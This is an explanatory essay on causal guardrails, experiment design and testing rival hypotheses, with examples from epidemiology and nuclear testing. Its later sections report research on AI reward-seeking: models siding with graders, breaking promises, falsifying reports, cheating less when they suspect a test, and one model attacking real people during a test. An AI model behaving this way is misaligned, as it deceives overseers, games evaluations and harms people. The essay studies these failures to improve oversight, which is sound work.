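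Designers can also use a prior that makes large effects less likely without ruling them out. Suppose the prior for b in the hidden-cause model is a bell curve centred on 0, and the search may consider values down to 1.92 nats below the peak. With the same log, the highest risk for setting X to 3 is 4.9% if the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, 22% if it is 0.25 and 99.9% if it is 1. A 5% threshold would therefore allow the action under the first prior and block it under the other two.

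It would therefore help if a guardrail reported the rival it found along with the risk, because a figure of 99.9% alone would give people nothing to check. For example, an effect of 2 requires a hidden variable that accounts for at least 80% of the variance of X. Someone who knows what normally affects X may be able to say whether such a variable could exist, or measure it.

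## Which experiments tell the rivals apart?

An experiment can tell two hypotheses apart if they predict different results for it, and it need not be the dangerous action. In the two-variable example, setting X to 0.5 about eleven times is enough, on average, to favour A over B by 20 to 1 if A is true, with no more risk than leaving X alone. An experiment can also reveal that the system has failed to consider a rival, because the results may fit its existing hypotheses badly. Applying the results to the real action still requires assumptions.

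### Choosing the experiment

In 1965, Hunter and Reiner proposed the basic rule for choosing between experiments, which is to pick the one on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) describes this rule and its successors, along with software for applying them to complicated industrial models. For two hypotheses, Hunter and Reiner's score is the squared difference between the predicted averages. If someone sets X to x, A predicts an average of 0.8x for Y and B predicts 0, so the score is 0.64x².

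This score is 0 at X = 0, which suggests that the experiment would be useless. It wouldn't be. With X held at 0, A predicts that Y will vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 and B predicts 1, so enough trials would separate them by the spread alone. Box and Hill criticised the rule in 1967 for ignoring noise and uncertainty in the predictions. For hypotheses that predict averages m and variances v, their score is

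P(A) × P(B) × [v_A/v_B + v_B/v_A − 2 + (m_A − m_B)² × (1/v_A + 1/v_B)].

The score is an upper limit on how much we expect the next observation to reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. If A and B are equally likely, the score is 0.28 at X = 0, 0.44 at X = 0.5 and 5.7 at X = 3.

Both scores rise with the size of X, so a program that maximised either of them would choose the most dangerous setting available. Designers therefore have to add a limit on harm. Box and Hill's score also contains the probability of each hypothesis. If the system does not include A among its hypotheses, P(A) is 0 and every experiment scores 0, including the ones that would reveal the mistake.

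### The example with a small dose

Suppose an operator sets X to 0.5 and records Y. Under A, Y has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.6, so it exceeds the harm threshold of 2 about 0.4% of the time. Under B, the risk is 2.3%, the same as if the operator left X alone.

If A is true, each trial adds on average

ln(1/0.6) + (0.6² + 0.4²)/2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.27 nats

to the log-odds in its favour. If B is true, the corresponding figure is 0.60 nats in favour of B. Odds of 20 to 1 take about 3 nats, which gives eleven trials in the first case and five in the second. Other settings of X compare as follows:

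| Set X to | Harm per trial under A | Harm per trial under B | Average trials to 20 to 1 if A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2.3% | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 11 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.3% | 1 | 1 |

Setting X to 1 would be quicker than setting it to 0.5, and the risk would still be below 3%, but it would leave less room for error if A's slope is a little steeper than 0.8.

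Eleven trials is only an average, and luck matters in a series this short. If A is true, the odds have about an even chance of being at least 20 to 1 after eleven trials, and a 95% chance after around 30. A guardrail may need less evidence. It blocks setting X to 3 once the averaged risk exceeds 5%, which happens when the probability of A passes 3.8%. If that probability starts at 1%, about five trials at X = 0.5 will typically raise it past this threshold.

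However, the trial's safety is also a prediction. The 3% ceiling holds under A and B, but the earlier search found a hypothesis in which X has an effect of 2 on Y and a hidden variable masks it. Under that hypothesis, setting X to 0.5 gives Y a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.8, and the risk of harm is 23%. A system that has left out a rival hypothesis may misjudge the experiment as well as the action, so it makes sense to start with changes that operators can reverse.

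### Testing until the survivors agree

Box and Hill's procedure ends when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability or the money runs out. A guardrail does not need a single winner. It needs the remaining hypotheses to agree about the actions it may have to judge, and Khanzadeh and colleagues built their method, Interventional Separation Selection, around that condition. Each intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from the present state, and the user sets a limit on cost. The method then runs a loop:

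1. List every candidate that fits the records.
2. Look for an intervention within the limit on which at least two candidates disagree, normally the cheapest.
3. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted a different result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates any two survivors.

The case for intervening rests on the lower bound described in the first section. A system that only observes gets the same records whether A or B is true, so it gives the same answer in both cases. Its errors in the two cases must therefore add up to at least the distance between A's and B's predictions. For setting X to 3, the two predicted risks are 73 percentage points apart, so any single estimate is off by at least 36 points under one of the hypotheses. More records cannot reduce this minimum error.

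If the true hypothesis is among the original candidates, the loop never removes it in step 3, because its predictions match the results. When the loop stops, the survivors all agree on every intervention within the limit. The true hypothesis is still among them, so they are all right about those interventions, including the ones nobody ran. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this a certificate, and anyone can check the stopping condition without knowing which survivor is true.

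The theorem assumes exact results. A version for continuous quantities allows a known error in each result and certifies agreement to within a tolerance. For A and B, an operator could therefore treat the average of Y over many trials as one result. When the records are noisy, the true candidate may not be among those that fit best. The method then keeps candidates that fit slightly worse as well, and the certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

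If the candidates fall into 1,000 groups that differ somewhere within the limit, and each experiment has a yes-or-no result, any method of producing a certificate needs at least ten experiments in the worst case, because nine such results can distinguish only 512 groups. Finding the separating experiment that uses the fewest resources is also computationally hard in general, though manageable when each experiment changes only a few variables.

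Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on the coloured-digit images from the first section, using 18 networks built so that they could check every certificate. For each network, an auditing program received 3,000 ordinary images and the network's responses. This data left almost all of the relevant causal details undetermined. The program could then edit single digits and observe how the output changed.

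Certifying how a network would respond to every edit within the cost limit took an average of 13.6 edits per image. Random edits with the same stopping rule took about eight times as many. The true description was among the candidates in 96% of cases, and all 1,728 runs in those cases produced a correct certificate.

The void certificates mentioned in the first section came from three networks whose internal structure none of the candidates described. The same failure can occur in the two-variable example if the system holds only B and the hidden-cause account. If the operator can set only X, no available experiment separates these two, so the loop stops without running any and certifies a risk of 2.3% at X = 3, even if A is true.

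As a remedy, Khanzadeh and colleagues propose running some interventions at random and comparing the results with the surviving candidates' predictions. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of the void certificates. A program that chose all its interventions at random refuted the faulty set of candidates in 97% of runs. The efficient method, which chose interventions on which the candidates disagreed, was worse at detecting its own mistake because it didn't test predictions they all shared.

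Random tests are less reassuring when errors are rare. A 95% chance of catching candidates that are wrong about a share ρ of interventions requires about 3/ρ random tests, which is 60 tests if ρ is 5% and 3,000 if it is one in a thousand. If that one intervention in a thousand is the catastrophic one, relying on random testing alone for a guardrail would be unwise.

### When the rival is not on the list

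Posterior predictive checks cannot detect A in the passive log, but they can once the data include experiments. Suppose B is the system's only hypothesis, A is true, and the operator sets X to 0.5 fifty times. B predicts that the average of Y will be close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.14, but the actual average will usually be near 0.4. A check on the average with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the error about 93% of the time, even if nobody has thought of A. At X = 1, thirteen trials are enough to match that detection rate.

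The choice of statistic can determine whether a wrong model is detected. Olofsson and colleagues describe a widely used chi-squared test, which adds up the squared prediction errors and discards a model if the total is too large. Unlike Box and Hill's ranking, it can discard every model on the list. But under A, with X set to 1, Y has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36, so its square averages 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. B also predicts an average square of 1. The test would therefore pass B indefinitely, even though averaging the same readings would show that B is wrong within a couple of dozen trials.

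An automated system also has to choose the right experiments, and common methods may avoid them. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible experiments. The system's model has an unknown quantity that affects the result of the first experiment, and it predicts an average of exactly 0 for the second. The actual average for the second is not 0. A system that picks experiments to learn about the unknown quantity will always choose the first, because its model implies that the second would reveal nothing about that quantity, and so it never discovers the error.

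*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) warns of the same failure, in which a program gets stuck on similar questions because it accounts only for uncertainty within its model. In simulations for *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), choosing experiments adaptively worked better than choosing them at random when the model had the right form, but led to worse predictions when the model was a straight line and the true relationship was curved.

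Ma, Gao and colleagues propose choosing experiments that the whole current class of models would struggle to explain. Their program suggests a change to the class, such as adding an outside force, together with an experiment that would show whether the change is needed. It then computes a ratio:

evidence = (probability the alternative gave to the results in advance) / (highest probability that any one model in the class gives them).

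If the class contains the truth, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, for the same reason that a gambler with no edge rarely multiplies a stake twentyfold. The program can therefore check the results after every experiment without raising the false-alarm rate. The alternative only has to predict better than everything in the class, even if it is not true itself.

The phrase "any one model" matters because a flexible class of models can often fit a single surprising result. Suppose the system holds B but allows for an unknown constant shift in Y whenever someone touches the controls. If A is true, trials at X = 0.5 alone would give an average Y near 0.4, and the system would infer a shift of 0.4. If the operator alternates between X = 0.5 and X = −0.5, the averages would be 0.4 and −0.4, and no constant shift explains both.

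In 400 simulated systems whose starting models lacked a mechanism, the program recovered the right one in 89.5% of cases with at most 32 experiments. The recovery rate was 58% when experiments were chosen because the candidate models' predictions differed, and 47% when experiments were spread evenly. In another 200 systems, the missing mechanism was not among the changes the program could make. The program correctly reported that its list of changes was inadequate in 88% of these systems and accepted a false model in 5.5%. Such reports are useful for a guardrail because it can refuse to approve an action once its hypotheses have failed, even if it has no replacements. However, the simulated systems were small, and the program had trained on thousands of similar ones.

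An agent can run informative experiments and still not find the right hypothesis. *Unsatz* (2026) examined 490 failed attempts by AI agents to work out the laws of simulated worlds, in which the agents had to buy their own experiments. In 448 of the failures (91%), the experiments contained enough information, because the true form of the law passed the hidden tests when fitted to the same data. In some of these cases, the fit succeeded only when it started from the true coefficients. The researchers also swapped hypotheses and data between agents. Where a GPT agent had succeeded and another agent had failed, GPT's law passed with the failing agent's data in 193 of 210 cases, but the failing agent's law passed with GPT's data in only 11 of 197.

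### How many people had already caught Covid-19?

A separating experiment can be a new measurement, with no intervention at all. In March 2020, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, fitted a standard epidemic model to the United Kingdom's first 15 days of Covid-19 deaths. In that model,

deaths so far = population × share at risk of severe disease × chance of dying if severely ill × share infected about 17 days earlier.

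Nobody knew the share at risk. If it was ten times smaller, a virus that had arrived earlier and infected ten times as many people by the relevant date would produce the same deaths. Three scenarios reproduced the death counts closely. R₀ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and the last column, which follows from the other figures, is the number each case would go on to infect if life returned to normal:

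| R₀ | Share at risk | Infected by 19 March | New infections per case without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1% | 36% | 1.4 |
| 2.75 | 1% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 2.25 | 0.1% | 68% | 0.7 |

An epidemic grows when the last figure is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. The three scenarios fit the same past deaths but gave different predictions about lifting restrictions. In the third, most people were already immune and the country could have reopened, while in the other two, reopening would have made the epidemic grow again. The Week's *New Oxford study suggests millions of people may have already built up coronavirus immunity* took the hopeful view that restrictions might ease sooner than expected.

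Other scientists objected at once, as Sayburn reported in *Covid-19* (2020). The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson pointed to Italian villages where researchers had swabbed every resident, and said infections there were far below the levels in the Oxford scenarios. Mark Woolhouse, another epidemiologist, said that widespread past infection would greatly change long-term expectations but not the immediate policy of protecting hospitals. Both sides agreed that antibody blood tests, which can show who has had the virus, would settle the matter. Lourenço and colleagues' main point in their paper was an urgent call for surveys using these tests.

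Ward, Atchison and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic*, reported home tests on more than 100,000 adults. By mid-July 2020, 6.0% had antibodies, with 13.0% in London. The survey left out children, and some infected people may have had weak or fading antibodies. But if even 36% of people had been infected by March, at least five out of six of them would have had to test negative to produce a figure of 6% in July. *Tracking the incidence and risk factors for SARS-CoV-2 infection* found antibodies in 17% of stored blood samples from pregnant women in north-west London by September.

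The survey therefore ruled out all three scenarios. They implied about one death per 700 infections or one per 7,000, but Ward and colleagues estimated one per 110. A system that held only these three hypotheses and compared them with each other would have moved towards the lowest figure, 36%, and still been badly wrong. Comparing each hypothesis directly with the survey would have shown that none of them fitted. The government learned this without lifting restrictions to see what happened.

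### When nobody can try the action itself

Sometimes the operator can't set X, even to 0.5, but an experiment on something else may still help. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest turning on a sprinkler to help learn what rain does. They also cite a proof that researchers can tell any two distinct linear causal models apart if they can intervene on every variable.

In the two-variable example, the operator could set Y to 0.5, which rules out harm during the trial, and watch X. Under B, X would move to an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and under A it would not respond. This is the small-dose experiment with the roles reversed, so it takes about five trials on average to reach 20 to 1 if A is true and eleven if B is.

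If the system also considers a hidden common cause, this experiment may not settle how risky it is to set X to 3. X does not respond to Y under that hypothesis or under A, so a trial in which X does not respond rules out only B. The risk of setting X to 3 is 75% under A and 2.3% under the hidden common cause. Setting X itself to a small value would be more useful, because it separates A from both hypotheses that predict low risk.

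Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER-FM*, use the term "surrogate experiments" for experiments on variables other than the one the action would change. They distinguish cases where passive data already determine the action's effect, cases where a surrogate experiment determines it, and cases where a surrogate experiment may only narrow the range of possible answers. If the experiment's results are known perfectly, they cannot widen that range, but they may leave it unchanged, for instance if the experiment changes a variable unconnected to the others.

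Researchers trained a neural network on simulated systems to combine passive records with surrogate experiments. In linear Gaussian systems, its average squared error was 95, against 472 for a version given the same amount of purely passive data. In systems with more complicated mechanisms, the errors were nearly equal (289 against 299). On a laboratory device with coloured lights and sensors, the network had to predict the effect of the red light from passive records and experiments on the green one. The errors there were 6,810 and 6,861, a difference well within the uncertainty. The method also assumes that every mechanism the experimenter leaves alone works the same way in each experiment. It improved predictions in simple systems, but these results do not yet justify using it to approve a dangerous action in a complicated one.

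Choosing a surrogate is a problem in its own right, since even seven yes-or-no variables allow 16,384 different experiments. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, rank experiments by how much they are guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever the result:

guaranteed narrowing = width of the range now − largest possible width afterwards.

In one example, the question is what share of people would get an outcome with a treatment but not without it. Passive data alone place the answer between 0 and 60%. An experiment that treats everyone is guaranteed to narrow that range to at most 50 points, and so is one that treats nobody. Running both guarantees a range of at most 40 points. On random and standard benchmark diagrams, simple rules identified 50% to 88% of the candidate experiments as useless before anyone ran them.

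These rankings take the causal diagram as given. If the diagram shows only an arrow from Y to X, as in B, passive data already determine the effect of setting X, so the range has zero width and every experiment counts as useless. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate score for experiments that would detect a failure of the model. A guardrail would need to reserve part of its budget for such experiments.

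Researchers may also measure a substitute outcome when the real one is too slow or too harmful to wait for. Doctors misjudged encainide and flecainide by relying on one such substitute, the suppression of extra heartbeats. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) gives conditions for inferring a long-term effect from an early measurement, including that the measurement must account for the treatment's effect on the final outcome and that its values in the experiment must also occur in the older records that link the two. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026) adds that some definitions of a valid substitute depend on how each person's early change relates to their later change. Even a perfect experiment generally cannot establish this relationship, because nobody can both receive a treatment and go without it.

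Small doses have a similar weakness, which is worse when Y does not respond. If Y responds at X = 0.5 as A predicts, and no hidden variable is involved, then ordinary readings with a high X show what setting X high would do. That is a good reason for the guardrail to block the action. If Y does not respond, the trial is the only evidence, because under B high readings of X show nothing about the effect of setting X. The trial covers only 0.5, and X might have no effect up to 2 and then open a valve. A small trial therefore supports blocking a large action better than approving one.

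Operators can narrow this gap by raising the dose in steps. Suppose engineers are confident that raising X by 1 raises the average of Y by at most 1 and leaves its spread unchanged. If Y has not moved at any setting up to 0.5, its average at X = 3 could still be as high as 2.5, which would mean a 69% risk of harm. If Y has not moved at any setting up to 2.5, its average at X = 3 is at most 0.5 and the risk is at most 6.7%. Steps of 0.35 would keep the risk at each new setting below 5%, and eight of them would take X from 0.5 to 3. These risk estimates depend mostly on the engineers' limit on the slope, which the trials can contradict only at the settings they reach.

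Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that some version of this problem is unavoidable. If two candidates agree about every permitted experiment except setting X to 3, any method that certifies the answer for X = 3 has to set X to 3. To avoid that experiment, the operator has to rule out one of the candidates on other grounds, find a measurement that was not on the list, or leave the action blocked.

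## Can an AI's behaviour so far reveal how it will act in a new situation?

An AI's past behaviour shows how it will act in a new situation only if the plausible explanations of that behaviour predict the same action there. Two common explanations fit the same record but lead to different predictions about what happens when supervision fails or ends. The result of an action often depends on what an AI does next, so a guardrail needs hypotheses about AI agents as well as about the physical world.

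Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent release its changes without review. The agent has made 10,000 changes so far, and an automated grader has scored each one. The guardrail could hold two hypotheses about the agent:

- Developer hypothesis: the agent does what its developers want.
- Grader hypothesis: the agent does what it expects its grader to reward.

If the grader has always rewarded what the developers want, both hypotheses predict the same 10,000 changes, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. If the risk of harm from unreviewed releases is 0.1% under the developer hypothesis and 20% under the grader hypothesis, the average risk at even odds is about 10%. A guardrail that blocks plans with a risk above 5% would therefore block this one, but it would approve the plan if it used only the developer hypothesis.

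In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the behaviour the grader hypothesis describes "reward-seeking". The term covers agents that value reward for its own sake and agents that please the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. An agent of the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing graders that could no longer affect it.

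The grader's mistakes could help distinguish between the hypotheses. Suppose that when the grader rewards a wrong answer, the agent still gives the right one 95% of the time under the developer hypothesis but only 5% of the time under the grader hypothesis. Two of these tasks would usually be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. But someone has to notice that the grader was wrong, and developers who notice will normally correct the mistake. If nobody notices, training rewards the wrong answer and makes the grader hypothesis more likely to be true.

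### Earlier versions of the problem

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a simpler case, which they called goal misgeneralisation. They trained an agent on a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" both fitted everything the agent had done. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Højmark and colleagues mention this experiment alongside a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Moving the coin is an easy and convincing experiment, partly because the agent had no concept of being tested.

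Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Suppose people train an AI to answer questions about the world, using questions whose answers they can check. The resulting AI might report what is true, or it might report what a person would believe after seeing the evidence. These two possible AIs give identical answers as long as people's beliefs about the training questions are correct, but they diverge when the evidence is misleading, for example when a faulty camera shows an occupied room as empty. The two meanings of recorded harm discussed earlier create the same ambiguity. It affects the guardrail too, since a guardrail is an AI that answers questions.

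### LawZero's reply

The 2026 guardrail design by Bengio and colleagues addresses this problem through the format of its training data. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the dataset records that the engineer wrote this. It records "the bridge is safe" as a fact only if the statement comes from a source such as a direct measurement, a proof or a completed computation. Users then ask about harm in the factual form, so the question is about the bridge rather than what an engineer would say.

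Few everyday claims appear in the factual form, so the Predictor has to learn what that form means in new subjects. As described earlier, the system must consider whether a claim is true when it explains why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect this rule to help, because a single fact about the bridge can explain what forty people wrote about it more simply than forty separate explanations can. They present this as an unproven premise to test. The system also has to state its intermediate explanations in ordinary language and give each one a probability, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

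In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the approach, Bengio (2025) describes the protection as one-sided. The AI can classify a statement as true, false or unknown. At worst, it learns to confirm only what people could have worked out themselves and answers "unknown" to everything else. It would then withhold knowledge, but its confident answers would still be reliable. Because future harm is uncertain, the guardrail checks whether the posterior probability of harm lies within a certain range, which does have a definite answer. If the AI answers "unknown", the guardrail blocks the action. The argument applies in the limit of ample data and computing power.

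Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved the problem. The network might have beliefs that it cannot put into words, and part of it might pursue its own goal while still producing coherent explanations. They argue that the guarantees don't require a full solution, because such a network would need to make many coordinated errors to be dangerous, which is very unlikely under their wider safety argument. Bengio also cannot rule out that the meanings of statements drift during training, and suggests tests to detect this.

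The one-sided protection depends on the recorded facts being true. If readings from a faulty instrument enter the dataset as facts, they favour an AI that predicts the readings over one that predicts the truth, as with the disabled injury sensor in the earlier example. That AI's confident answers could then be wrong whenever the instrument is wrong.

### What behaviour alone can establish

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer from an agent's past behaviour. To favour the observer, they assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and always chooses the decision with the best expected outcome according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, and that the observer knows what outcome the agent is trying to achieve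 and has data on the results of each possible decision. However, the observer cannot see the agent's model, and several models may fit the same behaviour.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0. Among the other patients, a third recover with either treatment. The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have learned:

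| Recovery rate | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 60% | 40% |
| With the second drug, first model | 80% | 20% |
| With the second drug, second model | 40% | 80% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. An AI's record does not show which model it has.

The paper gives a formula for the smallest advantage that treatment 1 could have over treatment 0 in any model that fits the record. In the simplest case, where the AI has no other information about the patient, it is

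P₁(good blood pressure, recovers) + P₀(good blood pressure, does not recover) − 1.

P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in training under each treatment. Here the result is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives −0.8, so the AI may believe that treatment 1 is anything from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better. These limits come from the Manski bounds described earlier, which are 60 points wide for each treatment because 60% of the training patients did not have good blood pressure.

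An observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the first result is above zero. With the same recovery rates, that would require more than two thirds of training patients to have good blood pressure. If half or fewer had it, no recovery rates could raise the result above zero, because the two probabilities could not add up to more than 1. If a condition never occurred in training, an observer cannot tell from the record which treatment the AI will choose for it.

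Records from several environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also relax some of their assumptions. When they allow the AI's beliefs about the training environment to be slightly wrong, the range in the example widens to between −55 and +88 points.

In all of these cases the AI has the same goal as its developers, which is for patients to recover. Confirming the developer hypothesis would still leave the AI's behaviour uncertain, because it could have the right goal but a mistaken model of the new situation.

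The uncertainty grows if the AI pursues a proxy, an internal measure of success that only correlates with recovery. Without an assumption about how the two are related, an observer can learn nothing about new situations from the record. Suppose the proxy registers success in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, for both treatments and at every level of blood pressure. The range is then −64 to +82 points. This assumption alone can never rule out a treatment, because the lower limit is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, which is always negative. The observer would also have to know how often the proxy registers success when a patient does not recover. Similarly, knowing that graders usually reward good work is not enough without knowing how often they reward bad work.

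### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, tested the developer hypothesis against the grader hypothesis by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed.

They did this by training models further on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to copy.

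Both sets give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that others wanted the same thing. A model trying to please users might therefore have followed the grader's preference because it believed users shared it. When the preferences conflict, the two hypotheses predict opposite results.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from one run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Neither version had received safety training. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

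| Version | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The developer hypothesis predicts more broken promises in the right-hand column, because the leadership wants the task done in those cases. Both versions broke fewer promises there, and the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports, showed a similar change.

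Alternatively, the late version may have absorbed the documents better. To test this, the researchers taught four versions of o3 about harmless preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another in pairs. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, whereas better absorption would probably have affected every pair.

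They also tried the method on models with known loyalties, having trained each one to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader in three of four tests. Models became more sensitive to the grader after another organisation trained them to cheat on coding tests. In one of them, the average gap on a style preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

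### Do instilled beliefs resemble natural ones?

Some evidence suggests that they do. Earlier research cited by Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs instilled in this way carry over to related tasks, survive hostile questioning and have internal representations close to those of real facts. Without any special documents, two versions of o3 also wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of runs in tests designed to detect reward-seeking.

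However, a model usually forms beliefs about its grader and its developers together. If a coding task includes a test for speed, the model has reason to think both the grader and the developers want fast code. The experiment deliberately breaks this connection, much as setting X by hand breaks the link from Y to X under hypothesis B. This helps separate the hypotheses, but the 87% is not an estimate of how often the model would break promises in ordinary use.

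The researchers also changed the standard training method to make the new beliefs come to mind more readily, so those beliefs may have influenced behaviour more than natural ones would. The extra training could also have had other effects. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often.

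The growth in the gap between early and late versions is more reliable than any single percentage, since both versions learned from the same documents, but it still comes from one training run. A small gap in another model would be hard to interpret because it might only mean that the beliefs had not taken hold. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results. A guardrail could reasonably count a large gap as evidence for the grader hypothesis, but a small gap would be much weaker evidence against it.

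### When the model suspects a test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example from the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. An agent that wants to please the user would do this, and so would one that expects the test to reward pleasing the user.

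Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening.

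A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an agent always passes a safety test under the developer hypothesis. Under the grader hypothesis, it passes whenever it suspects a test and half the time otherwise. If q is the share of runs in which it suspects a test, then

P(pass | grader hypothesis) = q + (1 − q)/2.

If the agent never suspects a test, the rival hypothesis gives it a 50% chance of passing each one, and five passes in a row favour the developer hypothesis by more than 20 to 1. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, that chance rises to 98%, and it takes 149 passes in a row to exceed 20 to 1. If it always suspects a test, both hypotheses predict that it will pass every time, so passes provide no evidence for either.

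The 96% should not go straight into this formula, because considering a possibility is different from believing it or acting on it. How often the model suspects a test in real use also matters, because tests become misleading when the model can tell them apart from real work. A model that suspected a test just as often in its everyday work, and for the same reasons, would behave there as it did in the tests.

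The evidence on whether AIs behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of testing to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, behaviour changed.

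peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured this directly in a small experiment on another Anthropic model, in a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%). peralice describes the work as very tentative.

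In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured improved their results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. This fits the grader hypothesis, but a model whose goal was to do what its developers asked would also find the description useful. All six models in the study did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real work, so tests can make a model look less safe than it is.

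Even so, bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour. In the calculation above, one failure would rule out the developer hypothesis, while a pass would barely change the odds. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulations of the situation, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

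More realistic tests could restore some of the value of a pass. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes running the new model on real past conversations with identifying details removed. This should make tests harder for the model to recognise, but it covers only the kinds of situation that have already come up. For example, a company that has always reviewed its coding agent's changes has no records of unreviewed releases to build such a test from.

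## How much probability should be kept for explanations nobody has proposed?

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it yielded 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

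The usual explanation, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog repeats, is that the fuel contained two kinds of lithium and the designers thought only lithium-6 would react. Earlier measurements could not have contradicted this assumption. Lithium-6 produces tritium, a fusion fuel, even when slow neutrons hit it. Lithium-7 does so only with neutrons above about 3 million electronvolts, and the detailed wartime measurements stopped at 0.8 million. At 14 million, an energy typical of fusion, lithium-7 produces about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6. The hypotheses that lithium-7 does nothing and that it reacts only with fast neutrons therefore both fit all the slow-neutron data, but they predicted different results for the bomb.

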